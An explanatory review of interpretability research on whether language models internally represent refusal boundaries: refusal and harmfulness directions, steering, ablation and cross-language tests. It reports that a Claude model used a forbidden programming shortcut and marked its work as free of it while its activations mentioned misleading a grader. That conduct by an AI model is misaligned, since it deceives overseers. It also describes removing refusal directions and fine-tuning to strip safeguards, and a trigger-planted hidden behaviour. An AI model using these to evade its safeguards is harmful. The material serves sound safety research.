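# Do language models internally represent the boundaries they are trained to respect?

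## What counts as an internal representation of a boundary

Companies train language models to follow instructions, but also to decline some requests and avoid some actions. For example, a model will explain how vaccines work but refuse to help poison a neighbor. A boundary is the line, set by training or instructions, between what a model may do and what it must not do. From the outside, a boundary is visible only as a pattern in the model's behavior. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, want to know whether something inside the model represents that line, or whether the model avoids certain outputs without representing it.

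*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the meanings of "represent" into three levels. In the most permissive sense, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A narrower sense requires that the information bear on the system's goals or be in a format that the rest of the system could use. The narrowest requires that the system actually use it. The review does not rank the three, since each suits a different kind of research, but the choice determines how much it means to say that a model represents a boundary. A model that has learned from a vast amount of text about crime will almost certainly carry information about which requests are harmful, whether or not it ever declines one, so it would represent harmfulness in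 the most permissive sense.

### Tokens, layers, activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every list and adds it to that list. Part of the update, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest transforms each token's list on its own. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is the sum of the token's starting list and all the updates added to it so far. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

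Developers first train a base model only to predict text. Given a dangerous question, a base model may continue with an answer, a refusal or ten more questions, depending on what is likely given the text it learned from. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. The model learns the boundary mostly in post-training, but the base model could already have some of what the boundary requires, such as a way of telling which activities hurt people. So a signal for harm found in a finished assistant may have formed before the model learned any of the rules it follows.

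### Directions, and a toy case

An activation of two numbers is a point on graph paper. An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where the same arithmetic applies. A direction is a vector in that space, and how far an activation extends along it may track a concept. Researchers call the assumption that concepts line up with directions the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It cites a fair number of counterexamples, including concepts that spread over curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces.

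The simplest recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means: average the activations over one set of inputs, average them over another, and subtract. Suppose a model's activations had just two numbers, and that harmful requests averaged (4, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). Then

(4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0).

On average, the two sets differ only in the first number.

Suppose a new request has the activation (2, 5). Steering means adding a direction to the activation or subtracting it, to see how behavior changes. Adding (3, 0) gives (5, 5), which moves the first number from near the harmless average to beyond the harmful one and leaves the second unchanged. Ablation means removing the activation's component along the direction, to see what the model can no longer do. Scaling (3, 0) to length one gives (1, 0). The component of (2, 5) along it is 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2, so subtracting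 2 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 5).

Ablation removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. Both become (0, 1), so later layers can no longer use the first number to tell the two kinds of request apart. This is not the same as making a harmful activation look harmless, because harmless requests average 1 on the first number and ablation sets it to 0. The arithmetic also does not show what the first number represents. If the harmful requests also happened to contain more violent words, the subtraction would still give (3, 0). A difference in means shows that two sets of inputs differ along some direction, but not which of the many differences between the sets that direction tracks.

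### What the other tools can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. In the toy case, it might learn to output "harmful" whenever the first number exceeds 2.5. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to find it. To check the probe itself, researchers can retrain it on random labels and see how much accuracy remains.

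Even when a direction in a model's activations separates two kinds of cases almost perfectly, it can remain unclear what that direction represents. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted hidden behavior, which appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger such as the year 2024. The experimenters built a detector from pairs of short exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no to whether it was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The experimenters' explanation was that triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector's success is therefore weak evidence that this particular direction meant "danger".

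Steering and ablation go further because they change the model's internals. If adding a direction consistently shifts a behavior, the direction influences that behavior. But steering may disturb several features at once or work through a route the model does not ordinarily take, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. If ablation destroys an ability, the removed component contributed to it. If the ability survives, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Neither method shows that a direction is the only internal structure that matters for a behavior. Barez and colleagues make this point about directions that can steer a model toward or away from refusing.

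Unlike all of these tools, a sparse autoencoder does not need a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. It is a small network that learns to convert each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to reconstruct the activation from that list. Each entry in the list has its own learned direction, which is called a sparse autoencoder feature. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The method can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, but the labels are guesses from examples, and a feature with a convincing label may play no part in the model's behavior. Several features may also duplicate one concept, a specific feature may absorb part of a general one, and in a poorly tuned autoencoder 10–50% of the features never activate.

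An activation verbalizer is a model that researchers train to describe an activation in words. In the Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one together with a second model that had to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They reasoned that a description good enough to rebuild from must contain much of the information in the activation. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals, but the descriptions still contained many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the text never mentions. Descriptions of broad themes were more often accurate than details, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could run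 these checks only on claims about the input text, because claims about what the model was computing can't be checked against that text. Barez and colleagues add that a verbalizer may reconstruct the original prompt and infer a plausible description from that, without analyzing the rest of the activation.

### Four things that could be the boundary

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the home address of an ex-partner. At least four different things inside the model could count as a represented boundary:

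- a judgment about the request: giving out this address could get someone hurt;
- the rule itself: handing out private addresses is not allowed;
- the decision to decline, meaning the state that tips the output toward a refusal;
- a policy that the model can state, so that a user who asks how it treats personal data learns that it does not give out private addresses.

"Judgment" and "decision" here refer to computations. In the philosophy paper *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) points out that a system's representations, in the sense that matters to cognitive science, need not be conscious or open to introspection by that system.

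Harm, prohibition, refusal and the statement of a rule don't always occur together, even in ordinary cases. If a shop instructs its assistant never to discuss a competitor's products, a question about those products is harmless but forbidden. An assistant may decline to open a file because it has no means of opening files, even though the request is harmless and no rule forbids it. If a novelist asks for a murder scene, a model could detect the violence and still write the scene. A model can also recite a rule that it breaks, or follow one that it never mentions.

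Whether a request is harmful, whether it is disallowed and whether the model declines it are harder to separate in experiments than in ordinary use. Experiments usually compare harmful requests with harmless ones, but the harmful requests are also disallowed, and the model nearly always declines them. A difference in mean activations between the two sets could therefore reflect any of the three properties, or a mixture.

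### Three strengths of evidence

For each of the four, a researcher might have evidence that the signal is readable, that it causes behavior, or that the model can report it.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a philosophical discussion of what language models know about grammar, matches kinds of experiment to kinds of claim, and the same matching applies to boundaries. A successful probe is evidence that a state correlates with a property. If performance drops after an intervention that reduces the information, that is evidence that the model uses it. If researchers shift the state toward the right answer and performance improves, that is evidence that the state had misrepresented the input. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, but gives a helpful answer when its harm signal is shifted toward "harmless", that is evidence that the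 signal had misrepresented the request. Such errors are a mark of representation in the stronger senses. Baker and colleagues note that a notion of representation that requires only carrying information leaves no room for them.

An internal state must do more than cause behavior to count as a representation. Yetman borrows a complaint from the philosopher William Ramsey that machine learning researchers apply "representation" to almost any causal step between input and output, which makes the term too loose to explain anything. Yetman instead asks whether the system's behavior depends on the state in a way that fits its content. A map of Toronto represents the streets for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who only uses it to soak up spilled milk, even though the map plays a causal role in both cases. So when researchers change a model's refusals by pushing on a direction, they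 show that the direction affects behavior, but they still need to check whether the changes make sense given what it supposedly stands for.

A model's own report of a boundary may sometimes be the strongest evidence that it represents one, but it is also the easiest evidence to get for the wrong reason. Post-training examples may contain the same sentence that the model later produces about itself, and a model can pick up general facts about AI assistants from its training text. The useful reports are therefore self-descriptions in a narrow sense, statements about how the model behaves that nobody trained it to make. Reports about internal states must meet a stricter standard. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), following a definition by Lindsey, counts such a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate. The internal state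 must causally influence it. That influence must stay inside the model, so a conclusion the model draws from noticing something odd in its earlier output does not count. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words. A statement like "I don't help with that" falls far short of these conditions on its own, although it may be accurate.

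A finding about boundaries therefore needs labels for which of the four contents it concerns and how strong the evidence is. For example, a probe that picks out harmful requests is readable evidence about a judgment, and an ablation that stops refusals is causal evidence about a decision, but neither alone is evidence about the rule.

### Must a model represent what it avoids?

A system can avoid forbidden actions without representing what is forbidden. A train, for example, stays off the road without representing roads. Something similar can happen with language models. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered text and showed that filtering could remove knowledge that serves as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. A model that lacks this knowledge stays within a boundary on bioweapons without needing to represent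 it.

Reflexes are a less trivial case. Yetman contrasts them, whether inborn or learned, with behavior that depends on internal stand-ins for features of the world. A model that refused whenever certain words appeared would have a reflex. It would refuse many of the requests it should, but it would also refuse the question about the frozen program and fail to refuse a dangerous request worded blandly.

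That failure is the main reason to expect more than reflexes in models whose boundaries hold up. Yetman gives four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables behavior toward the feature that survives small changes in circumstances; and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior. The third matters most here. A squirrel's ability to reach a bird feeder from many starting points is easier to explain with one representation of the feeder's location than with a separate physical account of each route. By the same reasoning, if a model declines a request in plain English, in French and as a riddle, the better explanation is a single internal state that stands in for what the three versions share. The strength of this argument depends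 on how well real boundaries survive such changes, which is an empirical question.

Even where the argument succeeds, the stand-in might be for harm rather than forbiddenness, because all three versions seek the same harmful thing. Yetman also restricts his account to representations that aim to fit the world, as a belief or a map does, and sets aside those that the world is supposed to fit, such as desires. A judgment that a request is harmful is clearly of the first kind. A rule is at least partly of the second, since breaking a rule does not make it false. A model might still represent the fact that requests of a certain kind are disallowed, and the four conditions would apply to that representation. It is unclear whether they apply to a rule as something that governs conduct, and they were not designed to settle this. Yetman is also neutral on whether the conditions are necessary, so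 his argument leaves open whether a model that failed one of them could still represent the boundary.

Researchers have arrived at five main readings of what they find inside models.

1. One internal direction carries the boundary: Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found in each of 13 open chat models a refusal direction, one whose strength controls whether the model declines a request.
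2. Judging harm and declining are separate: Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model treats a request as harmful whether or not it declines.
3. Refusal has many internal parts: *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) works with eleven refusal directions, and the dominant style of refusal varies with the direction that the experimenters steer along.
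4. Models know their own rules and can state them: Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, study models that accurately describe habits which training gave them, without any training to describe those habits.
5. Models represent a rule even while breaking it: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, that used a programming shortcut against instructions and marked its work as free of it, while the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader.

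## The view that one internal direction carries the boundary

The case for a single direction starts with an experiment by Arditi and colleagues on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their developers had used two kinds of safety training, so a result that held in all 13 was unlikely to come from one company's training method.

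For each model, the experimenters recorded activations just before the model began its answer to 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. They took the difference between the mean activations of the two sets and tested the resulting direction on 100 new harmful requests, in categories such as fraud, malware and harassment, and 100 new harmless ones.

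They scored each answer to a harmful request in two ways. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained any of a dozen stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, also classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The two scores can disagree. With the direction removed, Llama 3 70B answered a request for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat by explaining that no such evidence exists. The answer was harmless, but it did not count as a refusal because it contained no stock phrase. In another case, Qwen 72B opened with a stock phrase and then gave harmful material.

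The models refused nearly all the harmful requests before any intervention, and removing the direction largely ended this. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers with a stock refusal fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%. The second figure better measures whether the model still avoided harmful answers, because at least 14% of the answers contained neither a stock refusal nor anything the classifier flagged as harmful. Counting refusal phrases alone would therefore overstate the effect.

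Adding the direction had the opposite effect and made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B normally gives a list when asked for three health benefits of yoga, but with the direction added it refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list present continuous verbs, which it called illegal and unethical.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" claim

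Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" means that a model without the direction stops refusing, which the removal experiment tests. "Sufficient" means that adding the direction makes the model refuse even harmless requests, as in the yoga example.

The removal test used only harmful requests, so it does not show that the direction is necessary when a model declines for another reason, such as having no means of opening a file. Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the model, since later layers still have to turn the added vector into a sentence. A sufficient direction need not be the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering along any of several distinct directions raises refusal.

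Most of the evidence suggests that removing the direction does not reduce refusals simply by damaging the model. On most general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models' scores fell by less than 1% on average after the removal. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, on which all 13 models scored 1 to 6 percentage points lower. Some of those questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. So the direction seems to affect some answers that involve no refusal.

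With the direction removed, Llama 3 8B could still write the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to repeat it. This is a single example, but it suggests that the removal doesn't just stop the model from producing the words of a refusal, and that the direction acts on something more general than the choice of words.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, built a direction from words instead of whole requests. They took 96 prompts, added either a harm-related word or a neutral word of matching length to the end of each (for example "bomb" or "garden"), and averaged the differences in activation over 24 pairs of words. In eight models from four families, adding this direction to the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points. Subtracting it from prompts that ended with a harm-related word lowered refusal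 by 9 to 28 points. At half strength, the effects were smaller but had the same sign. Random directions of equal length moved refusal by at most 2 points, so the size of the change to the activations does not by itself explain the effect.

The direction that Zhang and colleagues tested also had a much weaker effect than a switch that turns refusal on and off. In the least responsive model, adding it raised refusal by only 4 points. Because they built it from words, it may differ from the direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

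### From controlling refusal to encoding the boundary

Arditi and colleagues claim that one direction mediates refusal, meaning that changes along it cause changes in whether the model declines. They do not make the further inference that the direction encodes the boundary, in the sense of representing which requests the model must not fulfil. They call "refusal direction" a functional description, and say that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

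A signal can control a behavior without containing the rule for when the behavior should occur. Cutting the wire between a smoke detector and its bell keeps the bell silent during a fire, and putting a current through the wire rings the bell when there is no fire. The signal in the wire is therefore necessary and sufficient for the ringing, but the detector measures the smoke, and the signal does not contain the rule for how much smoke should trigger the alarm.

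The refusals that the direction produces do not show whether it represents harm or only a tendency to refuse. With the vector added, Gemma 7B cited harm as its reason for not discussing yoga, as expected if the vector made yoga look dangerous. But the refusals that models learn often cite harm, so a vector that only pushed the model to decline could produce the same words.

Arditi and colleagues took the directions from four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models. The base models' activations aligned with the direction much more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, as the chat models' did. Because base models have had no post-training, the direction cannot be tracking a rule that post-training taught them. Arditi and colleagues conclude that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists.

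Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reaches a different conclusion for OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. He computed one direction from the base model and another from the finished assistant, and found a cosine similarity of 0.155 between them, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. This is about twice what a matched random comparison would give but still low, and he infers that post-training builds most of the refusal direction. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because Arditi and colleagues measured how base activations line up with a finished direction, whereas Reblitz-Richardson compared two separately computed directions in a different model. It remains open how much of the direction a model inherits from pretraining.

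In the same model, Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating the refusal direction reduced refusal from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgments almost unchanged (0.73 against 0.75). The drop in refusal is small because OLMo-3 refused only a quarter of the requests to begin with, but the comparison suggests that the direction does not represent right and wrong in general. It could still represent something narrower, such as harm, although Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness has a separate direction.

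The direction also does not seem to carry the policy that a model states. Arditi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B which of five requests it would accept. With the direction removed, it still said it would reject the same three, which included an explicit story and instructions for a firebomb. But its reasons no longer made sense. It said it would decline the firebomb question because the question was factual, not creative. This is one conversation with one model, but in it, what the model said it would do no longer matched what it did once the direction was removed. Of the four things that could count as a represented boundary, the evidence best supports treating the direction as the decision to decline.

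The 13 models also came from a generation that answered without first writing out long reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, can change whether it refuses as it writes out its reasoning. In such a model, the state just before the answer begins may determine less about whether the model refuses than it did in the chat models of 2024.

### The same direction in other languages

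If a single direction controls refusal, it should work in any language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and tested 572 harmful prompts in each language. They call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

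Removing a direction computed from English prompts substantially raised compliance with harmful requests in every language. In three models, Wang and colleagues also computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. Removing any one of them brought compliance close to or above 90% in all the safety-aligned languages. Adding the English, German or Thai direction brought compliance near zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why a direction computed from one language worked in others.

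The results are strong evidence that refusal in these models has a control that doesn't depend on language, but weaker evidence that this control contains the boundary. If the boundary were in the shared direction, it should have been in roughly the same place in each language. But before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

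Wang and colleagues explain the difference by how well the models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English for how cleanly its activations form two groups, but only 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. The explanation is incomplete, because Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though the model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful prompts in German. Still, it seems reasonable that the model has to recognize harm before the refusal direction can have any effect, and Wang and colleagues describe their own analysis as "downstream" of that recognition.

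The results were consistently weaker in Yoruba. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance only to 28%, while in most other languages compliance fell to zero. Yoruba was the only language tested with very few digital resources, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether it was typical of such languages.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia) and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with in each language, first without intervention and then after removing a direction computed from each language in turn.

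| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English and Belarusian directions transferred to the other languages. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, and removing it made the model comply less often in Bashkir, the opposite of the expected effect. The Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik.

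Raw percentages are hard to compare because a model that already complies with 92% of harmful requests has little room to comply more. Ivanova therefore divides the increase by the largest possible increase. For the English direction in Tajik, this gives (99.1 − 92.0) / (100 − 92.0), or about 0.89. For the Bashkir direction in Bashkir, it gives −1.30.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably change refusal in any language she tested. Her figures do not quite support this, because the Bashkir direction mostly failed but the Tajik direction worked in part. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible increase. Removing the Belarusian direction achieved only 56% of the possible increase in Tajik, and she counts that as successful transfer.

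The Bashkir direction also came from subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, but the model almost never refused in Bashkir, and the resulting direction did not control refusal. The method may pick up the decision to decline, and only where the model declines often enough. Another possibility is that the model does not recognize harm well in Bashkir, since the harmful and harmless prompts were barely separated (0.05, against 0.36 in English). The choice of layer may also matter, because Ivanova took her directions from layer 30 but found that the Bashkir direction lines up best with the English one at layers 35 to 40.

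Adding the English direction also did not reliably stop compliance in these languages. It lowered compliance from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

These results come from a single model and from machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and she trusts that check least for Bashkir. If some of the Bashkir prompts were garbled, the model may have complied because it did not recognize the requests as harmful, and the subtraction would then have shown little difference.

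## The view that judging harm and declining are separate

When a model complies with a harmful request, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and still not declined. The refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these failures. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests models on encoded prompts, points out that they need opposite repairs. A model that has lost the harm signal needs more or better safety data, while a model that has the signal but doesn't act on it needs a better link between the signal and its answer. The paper reports only behavior, because its attempt to tell the two failures apart with a probe did not hold up and was withdrawn.

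The single-direction experiments cannot show whether judging harm and declining are separate either, because harm and refusal nearly always occurred together in them. Zhao and colleagues looked for cases where one occurred without the other in three open chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

### Two positions in the prompt

The software around a chat model adds a few fixed markers after the user's words to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers. Attention lets both tokens draw on the entire instruction. But the models' refusals depended partly on the markers, which suggested that a model might assess the request by the end of the instruction and decide to decline only by the end of the prompt.

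To test this, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and those of harmless requests that it accepted. This gave two centers for each layer at each position. They then scored other requests by which center they were closer to:

score = cos(activation, refused-harmful center) − cos(activation, accepted-harmless center)

Here "cos" is cosine similarity. An activation with a similarity of 0.8 to the refused-harmful center and 0.5 to the accepted-harmless center has a score of 0.3, so it belongs with the refused harmful requests. An activation with a negative score belongs with the accepted harmless ones.

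The two centers differ in both harm and refusal, so testing which of these the grouping follows requires mismatched requests. Some were harmless requests that the model refused. Llama 3, for example, would not answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an ordinary trading strategy. Others were harmful requests that the model accepted. Many of these came from a separate benchmark, Sorry-Bench, because the models refused almost everything in the two collections that supplied the refused harmful requests.

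At the end of the instruction, requests grouped by whether they were harmful. Harmful requests that the model accepted mostly fell with the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it refused mostly fell with the harmless ones it accepted. At the end of the prompt, requests grouped instead by whether the model accepted or refused them. Both patterns held in all three models, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

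These are averages, and individual requests varied. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmless requests Llama 2 refused had clearly negative harm scores, while many but not all of the harmful requests it accepted had positive scores. So Llama 2 seems to have accepted some harmful requests because it failed to recognize them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the test at neighboring tokens, and only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of mismatched request by harm in all three models. This makes the result more fragile than if it had held over a stretch of the prompt.

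### Steering along each direction

Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction from each position. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction is the difference between those of refused and accepted requests at the end of the prompt. The harmful requests were mostly ones that the model refused, so the two subtractions compare much the same requests. The directions differ mainly in where in the prompt they come from, and further tests are needed to show that they represent harmfulness and refusal.

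Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations of harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse them. Refusal peaked at 94% for the harmfulness direction, at layer 9, and at 100% for the refusal direction, at layer 11. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models base refusal on the harm signal, but that this signal alone is not always enough to cause refusal.

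The two directions are also nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Moving an activation one unit along the harmfulness direction therefore moves it only about 0.1 units along the refusal direction. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests −0.14, although similarity between two directions is only roughly comparable to similarity between an activation and a direction. These figures suggest that the harmfulness direction does not cause refusals simply by containing a large part of the refusal direction.

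### The reply inversion task

Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse, so a refusal cannot show what the harmfulness direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which judging a request harmful and declining it should lead to opposite answers.

For example, the experimenters put the harmless request "how to kill the lights in my room?" into a sentence about what a user wants, then asked the models, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The models were to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Without intervention, they usually gave the correct answer, "No".

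If the experimenters add a direction that makes the rest of the network process the request as more harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly", but if the direction only pushes the model toward the words of a refusal, the answer should stay "No". A stronger harm judgment tends to produce a refusal in ordinary conversation, but here it produces an affirmative answer.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions affect models' answers about harm differently. When Qwen2 was asked whether harmless requests were harmful, adding the harmfulness direction changed its answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. They found similar patterns in Llama 3 and with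 other wordings of the question, such as whether the request conflicts with ethical standards.

The task is most informative alongside the ordinary steering experiment, because each rules out an explanation that the other leaves open.

| What the added direction might carry | Ordinary harmless request | Question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| A push toward refusal words | Refuses | "No" |
| A push toward agreement | Answers | "Certainly" |
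| A judgment that the request is harmful | Refuses | "Certainly" |

Only the last row predicts both results for the harmfulness direction in Llama 3. The two results together also address a general concern about steering from *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), that a direction which separates two sets of inputs well may cause the opposite behavior when researchers add it. A refusal direction that worked backwards in this way would have made Llama 3 refuse less in the ordinary test, but the harmfulness direction made it refuse more. This argument is weaker for Qwen2 and Llama 2, where the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals.

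For the refusal direction, a "No" after steering is weak evidence on its own, because the model would have said "No" anyway. Stronger evidence comes from subtracting the direction, which did not change the verdict on harmful requests and tended to produce "Certainly" on harmless ones. If the direction represented a judgment of harm, subtracting it should have made harmless requests look even safer to the model. The shift to "Certainly" makes more sense if the direction favors negative replies over affirmative ones.

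The "refusal direction" may not concern refusal at all, since "No" in this task answers the question rather than declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues describe the direction as carrying "surface-level" refusal signals. Yet Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 3 could still repeat a refusal sentence after they removed their own direction, which suggested that the direction did more than select words. These findings could both hold if the direction favors typical refusal openings but isn't needed for copying a sentence. Neither experiment settles whether the model has a general state for declining, separate from the words it has learned to decline with.

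The comparison is also flawed. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, so that it would affect only how the model processed the request. They added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing markers, because adding it to the earlier tokens alone had almost no effect in Qwen2. The opposite answers could therefore depend partly on where they added each direction. Comparing the two directions on the earlier tokens alone is fairer. This still separates them, because the harmfulness direction changed the verdict and the refusal direction did almost nothing, but it doesn't show them producing opposite answers.

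### Different harms have different directions

The harmfulness direction is an average over many kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction in Qwen2 for each of 11 categories, such as physical harm and privacy violation. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions computed from the same categories was 0.89.

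The differences affected behavior too. In the reply inversion task, Zhao and colleagues subtracted various harmfulness directions for harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting either that category's own direction or the one for adult content made the model answer "No" every time, as if the requests were harmless. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time, and subtracting the average direction across all categories only 52%. A single harmfulness direction therefore misses part of what the model represents about particular harms, while the decision to decline looks more uniform.

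Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, removed the part that all the categories' directions share and examined what was left of each. They used the same categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and matched each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. In one pair, the harmful request asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the harmless one asks for a plan for one to grow heirloom tomatoes. This matching makes each direction less likely to track topic or sentence form, although wording can still differ between the sets.

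They computed a general harm direction from all the categories together, then removed its component from each category's direction, using the same arithmetic as ablation. If the general direction captured everything the model represents about harm, adding the remainder should not make a harmless request look harmful.

The remainders for several categories raised "Certainly" answers, and those for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content raised them most in all three models. Some categories had little or no effect. The categories ranked in a similar order across models, with rank correlations (where 1 means an identical order) between 0.89 and 0.97 for harm judgments and between 0.59 and 0.80 for refusals. These models seem to differ less in which harms register most strongly than in which ones trigger refusal.

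In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals of only 1.0% of the same harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and refusals by 7.1%, but with about 100 test requests, these figures represent only a handful of cases. The first result is more striking because the harm judgment changed greatly with almost no refusals. However, a push toward agreement is also hardest to rule out there, because there are almost no refusals to show that the model treated the requests as harmful outside the task.

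The harm judgment and refusal are still related. Within each model, the categories that most affected harm judgments also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. Although each remainder was perpendicular to the general harm direction at the layer where Park and colleagues added it, adding it usually increased the alignment of later layers' activations with that direction, and by more than adding random perpendicular directions did. A low cosine similarity at one layer, like the 0.1 in Llama 2, therefore doesn't show that two signals are independent, because later layers can turn one into the other.

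### What fine-tuning changed

If refusal depends on a separate harm judgment, training a model to comply could leave that judgment in place. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models then began to accept harmful instructions that were not in those examples. The harm scores measured at the end of these new instructions barely changed, regardless of the number of training examples.

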